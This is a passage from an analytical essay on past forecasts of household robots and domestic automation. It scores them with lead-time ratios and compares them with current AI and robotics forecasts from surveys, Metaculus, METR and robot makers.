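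By 2010, however, 19% of American adults had tried a video call, far more than three million people. That would make the forecast late, with a ratio of at most (2010 − 1969) ÷ (1985 − 1969) = 2.6. *What lessons from Megamistakes continue to apply*, written 25 years after the book, makes the same point about several of Schnaars's failures. An error of 20 years can ruin a company that has invested in a product, but matters much less to someone trying to picture the distant future.

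Schnaars made an exception for computers, where even boastful forecasts had come true. Like Albright, he credited steadily falling costs and rising performance. The later essay suggests that computers also progressed because many kinds of company stood to gain from better ones, so progress did not depend on demand for one firm's product. Video calls eventually succeeded as a small addition to computers that people already owned.

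Muehlhauser commissioned a larger count, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which checked 435 forecasts from reports on technology, population, the economy and other subjects. A forecast with a single date succeeded if the event came within 30% of the lead time before or after that date, so a forecast could fail because the event came too early. By this rule, 152 forecasts (35%) succeeded. Eleven of the 61 forecasts from the 1964 RAND study succeeded, as did 12 of the 32 from Kahn and Wiener's book.

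Mullins found that forecasts based on numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for those based on expert opinion. But all except one of the 61 expert forecasts came from the RAND study, so the comparison shows more about that study than about experts in general. Long-range and short-range forecasts did about equally well, with success rates of 33% to 37%, unlike those in the household table. All the methods appeared to perform at least as well as random guessing, whose success rate she put at 21%, but Muehlhauser does not find that baseline convincing.

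She also concluded that forecasters were as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic about dates. But her statistical analysis covered only 236 of the 423 forecasts, because an error in years can be calculated only for events that have happened. In the household table, the same restriction leaves nine forecasts that were clearly early and 14 that were late, which is not a large imbalance. Including those that are still unfulfilled, abandoned or late at best raises the 14 to 35.

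In 2022 Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, scored the non-fiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, describes the study in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He chose the three because they are often called the "Big Three" of science fiction, not because their forecasts were known to be good. Arb's staff gathered about a third of the writers' non-fiction, searched it for predictions, and marked each as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. They also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prescient forecast with no trend to follow.

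| Predictions 30 or more years ahead | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share correct, without ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% |

The shares of correct predictions fall to 35%, 40% and 28% if the ambiguous ones count as misses. The three writers differed more clearly on difficult predictions, where Asimov got 10 of 21 right and Heinlein got 1 of 17. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average lead time of the same writer's dated ones. The scores are therefore better evidence of what the writers foresaw than of when they expected it.

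Karnofsky considers the record "fine" for casual guesses by people whose job was to entertain. Critics often combine two complaints, that past forecasters were overconfident and that they were unable to make interesting forecasts with a reasonable chance of being right. Karnofsky accepts only the first. He notes that there is no agreed standard for a good score, so readers have to judge how hard the predictions were.

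Luu reached a much worse verdict on the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Five of the eight he assessed got no firm score because their predictions were too vague, too few or mostly too far in the future to judge. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on the part of his 1997 book that Luu read, and the business writer Patrick Dixon scored 10% for a 1998 book. Like Edison, Dixon was right about the technology but wrong about how households would use it. He correctly forecast that telephone lines would become cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005.

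Luu objects that Karnofsky counts Kurzweil's forecasts as true when the volunteers marked them only "weakly true." Luu considers a forecast false if it is not true as written. Luu also thinks deep knowledge of a subject separates good forecasters from bad ones, citing the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions right, and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s. This conflicts with Wise's finding, and Luu admits choosing the successful forecasters from memory.

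The household cases suggest that expertise helps mainly where the technology is improving steadily. McCarthy and Thring were both experts describing their own work, but only McCarthy could extrapolate from falling prices.

### What lenient marking does

Other counts show much higher accuracy. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that about 80% of the dozens of predictions in a 1901 book by H. G. Wells were "at least partly" right. In 2019 the insurer Legal & General collected 150 predictions about smart homes, made since 1988, from more than 50 books, magazines, news outlets and industry reports, and found that 73% had come true.

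A prediction counted as having come true if it was possible in 2019. Rowe (2019), in *Study*, explains that the researchers sorted the predictions into "not possible", "not widespread" and "now widespread", and that 73% had become reality "in some form or another". Of those, 64% had done so within the predicted time, so about 47% of all the predictions came true on time (0.73 × 0.64). nextpit's *70% of smart home predictions since 1988 are now possible* instead gives 64% as the share of technologies that were widespread, so it is unclear how many had reached ordinary homes.

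The same change in marking greatly alters the success rate in the household table. Under Mullins's rule, which also fails forecasts that come true too soon, at most 14 of the 56 dated forecasts have succeeded so far, or 25%. Counting the early ones as successes raises the total to 21, or 38%. Ignoring the dates and accepting the disputed cases raises it to 40, or 71%, almost the same as Legal & General's figure.

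Legal & General marked the predictions generously, but it too found that those about cooking and chores were the least likely to be widespread. The robot butler forecast in 1988 had not appeared. Early forecasters had also expected the television to become the centre of the connected home, and according to Rowe, the smartphone was not among the 150 predictions.

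## What the record can and cannot say about today's AI forecasts

People still publish forecasts about housework with specific deadlines, and the first deadlines in one recent set have already passed. *The future(s) of unpaid work* (Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports a Delphi study of 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan, conducted between September 2020 and June 2021. The experts estimated how much of the time people spent on each of 17 unpaid domestic tasks machines could take over within five years and within ten. The averages were 27% and 39%.

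### Present forecasts for the home

| Task | Within five years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | 45% | 59% |
| Dishwashing | 33% | 47% |
| Cleaning | 34% | 46% |
| Cooking | 32% | 46% |
| Ironing and folding | 31% | 44% |
| Caring for an adult | 24% | 35% |
| Physical childcare | 12% | 21% |

The experts expected machines to take over 44% of the time spent on housework and 28% of the time spent on care within ten years. These averages give every task equal weight, so mending clothes counts for as much as cooking. The experts ranked grocery shopping first, which fits the past record because choosing and ordering goods mostly involves handling information. But they put dishwashing and ironing only 12 to 16 percentage points behind it, even though older forecasts about handling objects such as plates and shirts were much less accurate than those about handling information.

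Individual experts' estimates of the ten-year average ranged from 9% to 72%. British experts averaged 42% and Japanese experts 36%. Lehdonvirta and colleagues describe the British ten-year estimates as 33% higher than the Japanese ones, but that is the gap between the five-year estimates, 32% and 24%. British men were the most optimistic group, at 46%, and Japanese men the least, at 35%, while women in both countries averaged about 38%. Only 52% of Japanese men aged 20 to 59 reported doing any domestic work, compared with 88% of British men, and the researchers suggest that Japanese men therefore saw little demand for the machines.

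The five-year forecasts came due between September 2025 and June 2026. They are hard to score because the experts had to judge what technology could do, regardless of whether households used it, and "automation" meant any use of AI. By then, robots could fold most T-shirts in a laboratory, but hardly any household had one that folded the washing. Many of the experts ignored the instruction and considered what people would accept, including one who called automated care "the very last thing society will ever accept".

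Robot makers predict more automation, and sooner. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot who began building humanoid robots at MIT in 1992, cites the head of a humanoid company who expects such robots in 10% of American households, or more than 13 million homes, by 2030. Bank of America analysts expect worldwide humanoid shipments to rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, according to Fortune (2026). At a constant growth rate, makers would ship about 2.4 million over those five years to factories, shops and homes, less than a fifth of the number needed to meet the chief executive's forecast for American homes. Even the bank's figure for 2026 looks high, since makers had shipped only about 38,000 by the end of September.

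Others give later dates. Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for his optimism about robots, thinks a general-purpose humanoid for chores will take until about 2035, according to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, forecasts that the dexterity of deployed robots will "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He argues that current training methods ignore forces and inertia, which a hand has to control when it touches anything. Brooks has an interest too, because his company sells wheeled robots for warehouses.

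Rodney Brooks has published dated forecasts since 2018 and scores them every January. He expected a laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any American home, despite steps, clutter and narrow gaps, no earlier than 2026. He expected an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. In mid-2026 he wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that nobody had yet given the demonstration and that the two later dates were "in real danger" of being too soon. A "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event happens early, so these forecasts would be correct even if the robot never came. Brooks takes more risk with dexterous robot hands, which he expects to be generally available between 2030 and 2040, though he adds "I hope!" to the second date. He judges that he has been a little too optimistic overall, although many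 readers in 2018 thought him very pessimistic.

### Present forecasts for AI in general

In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports their combined forecast of an even chance by 2047 that unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. A similar survey a year earlier had produced 2060, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes, so the date is hardly firm. Wording made an even bigger difference. When the researchers were asked about the full automation of every occupation, their combined forecast for an even chance was 2116. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap reflects how people picture the two questions. RAND's automation panel also changed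 its date for the IQ machine when the organisers reworded the item.

Surveys of this kind often include folding laundry, but few people may answer any one item. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, and the laundry forecast in one of its tables rests on three people's answers. Their median forecast gave a 50% chance that the task would be done within five years, by 2024, and a 90% chance within 15 years. If Physical Intelligence's robots folding T-shirts and shorts counts, the task was done by early 2026, and the 2024 date has a lead-time ratio of at most 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4.

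The newest large panel has less to do with housework. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gathered forecasts in April and May 2026 of artificial general intelligence, defined as a system that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance that it would come before 2039 and a 25% chance that it would come after 2065.

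### Extrapolating task lengths and prices

The old forecasts that did best followed a measured trend, as with McCarthy's falling terminal prices. AI now has comparable measures. METR, which evaluates AI models, tracks the length of software tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours. If the trend continues, models will reach tasks that take a working month, about 167 hours, around September 2027. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would be mid-2028, so even a large error in the rate moves a short extrapolation by less than a year.

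Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $100 today would cost about 60 cents in two years.

Recent scores support this way of forecasting. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of their 172 questions now have answers. Neither group, judged as individuals, beat a simple program that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate but still did not clearly beat the trend.

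However, a trend only predicts what it measures. Moravec extrapolated computing power correctly but still got the chores wrong. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with checkable answers, so their length can't be used to predict when AI will change the economy, and is even less useful for predicting when robots will be able to clear a table.

Household robots have no comparable long data series. Bank of America expects the cost of materials for a Chinese humanoid to fall from $35,000 in 2025 to under $17,000 by 2030. That is about 13% a year, which is slow beside a 13-fold fall, and cost is not what keeps robots from loading dishwashers reliably. The BEHAVIOR Challenge has measured success at simulated chores, but it has had only two editions, each with different tasks. A forecaster of household robots in 2026 has more data to extrapolate from than Thring had in 1966, but much less than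 a software forecaster has.

### Adoption and effects

The old forecasts of social effects all missed their dates, and many products took decades to reach ordinary homes. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan similarly argue that human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has its effects, though they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones.

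Brooks gives rough figures for such delays in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He thinks research ideas take 10 to 20 years to reach a solid demonstration, even software typically takes 20 years or more to spread, and reshaping an economy takes over 50 years of large-scale use. His main example is the self-driving car. He first heard a talk about one driving on a motorway near Munich in 1987, and by August 2026 the leading American company, Waymo, had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. Online banking at home also took years to spread after the equipment for it was in place.

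ChatGPT is a strong counterexample to Brooks's 20-year figure for software, since it reached 1.2 billion weekly users in under four years. It could spread that fast because people already owned the phones and computers it runs on, whereas every household robot would have to be built and delivered. Even if AI spreads quickly, it may save less working time than its users expect, because people may write or program more when the work takes less time, as housewives did with laundry.

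### AI forecasts that were too slow

Forecasters have recently been too cautious about AI, which is the strongest evidence against reading the household record as a general warning about hype. In a Forecasting Research Institute study in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6%. AI won gold that month. On four measures of AI progress, including the medal, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

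The same people were too optimistic about physical technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the two groups' median forecasts were 0.32 and 0.60 million. The household table shows a similar division between information and physical work, though hydrogen plants and kitchen robots face different problems.

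A second set of forecasts covered only 2025. At the start of that year, 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, predicted the year-end values of several measures. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median predictions with the results.

| Measure | Value when they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning problems, where 1 equals a human expert | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
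| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faults in software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: security competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

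The forecasters were close on most of the benchmarks but underestimated revenue by nearly half. Many of them had extrapolated from growth of two to three times a year, and revenue actually grew about 4.8 times. Extrapolation can therefore produce forecasts that are too low. The forecasters also expected the public to worry about technology far more than it did, so they overestimated some effects and underestimated others.

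Mathematics produced a still larger surprise. In October 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus asked when AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) gives a median answer of December 2035 from 17 forecasters. AI helped to prove one of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. The question may stay open for a while, because Metaculus requires that the AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the proof. If the proof counts, the lead-time ratio is 2 ÷ 11 = 0.18, lower than for any forecast in the household table.

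Robotics has had at least one such surprise too. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 challenges for humanoid robots, including opening a door with a key and buttoning and hanging up a dress shirt. He expected them to take years. Within months, Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of them, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. The company could prepare for these specific tasks, which would not be possible for a robot working in an unfamiliar kitchen, but it still completed them sooner than Holson expected.

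### How far the comparison holds

The household record consists of a few famous forecasts, several of them about the same machine, so it cannot show how often forecasts about automating physical work fail.

Unlike today's forecasters, many of the twentieth-century ones were also promoting a project, selling appliances or telling a story. Members of today's panels give probabilities that others can score, and many have little to sell. But the RAND panel had no product to sell either, and it was still wrong about robots. Among the 2022 forecasters, those who were more accurate on the short-range questions did not consistently differ from the others in their views on the long-term risks, so a good short-range record is weak evidence that a forecast about 2050 will be accurate.

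AI may also change the pace of robotics. A general-purpose model can already control a simulated robot through some chores, and AI that writes software and helps with research could shorten the time between a demonstration and a product. No earlier forecaster had a tool like that, so if it works, the old lead-time ratios will overstate the delay. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, consider what would follow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They point out that robots have to be built rather than copied like software, so a breakthrough would bring forward the first sale of a robot by more years than its spread to half of homes. Brooks doubts a breakthrough will come soon because he thinks companies are collecting the wrong data.

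### Applying the old ratios to a present forecast

In October 2025, 53 forecasters on Metaculus (2024) gave a median date of August 2032 for a "reliable and general household robot". Half of the probability fell between April 2029 and June 2038. The lead time is 2032 − 2025 = 7 years. If the forecasters are wrong by the same proportion as an earlier forecaster, the robot will arrive in:

2025 + (earlier lead-time ratio × 7)

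The table applies this to four forecasts of simple household robots, which people can now buy, and seven forecasts of robots or automation for varied chores, which do not yet exist in reliable form. For those seven, the result is only the earliest possible year.

| Earlier forecast | Lead-time ratio | Year for the present forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov, 1964: simple household robots | 0.74 | 2030 |
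| Woller, 1985: robot vacuums floors | 1.6 | 2036 |
| Fredkin, 1975: floor-cleaning robot | 5.2 | 2061 |
| RCA, 1959: self-propelled floor cleaner | 8.4 | 2084 |
| Kurzweil, 1999: household robots everywhere | At least 1.35 | 2034 or later |
| *Los Angeles Times Magazine*, 1988: robot does chores | At least 1.52 | 2036 or later |
| Kahn and Wiener, 1967: automated housekeeping | At least 1.79 | 2038 or later |
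| Moravec, 1999: robots do a range of simple chores | At least 2.45 | 2042 or later |
| RAND, 1964: widespread household robots | At least 2.58 | 2043 or later |
| Woller, 1985: robot makes beds | At least 4.1 | 2054 or later |
| Thring, 1966: robot for all routine housework | At least 6.0 | 2067 or later |

The results span 54 years, from 2030 to 2084, while the middle half of the Metaculus forecast spans nine. The median result for the seven unfulfilled forecasts is 2042 or later. Some of those forecasts, including RAND's and Kurzweil's, were that robots would be common, whereas the Metaculus forecast is only about when someone will develop one, so their ratios may overstate the delay.

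The calculation also assumes that errors grow in proportion to the lead time. If the size of an error in years does not depend on the lead time, Kurzweil's minimum error of seven years would put the robot in 2039 or later, and Thring's of 50 years would put it in 2082 or later.

A more serious problem is that the old ratios depend on when the event Metaculus is forecasting happens. If a reliable household robot appears in 2032, Thring's ratio will be 66 ÷ 10 = 6.6 and Moravec's 33 ÷ 11 = 3.0, both worse than today, while the Metaculus forecast will score exactly 1.0. The present forecast could therefore be right even though earlier ones were far off. Similarly, RCA's publicist, then Fredkin, then Woller each expected a floor-cleaning robot within about five to ten years, and each came closer than the last. In 1985 nobody could have known that Woller's forecast would be the closest of the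 three.
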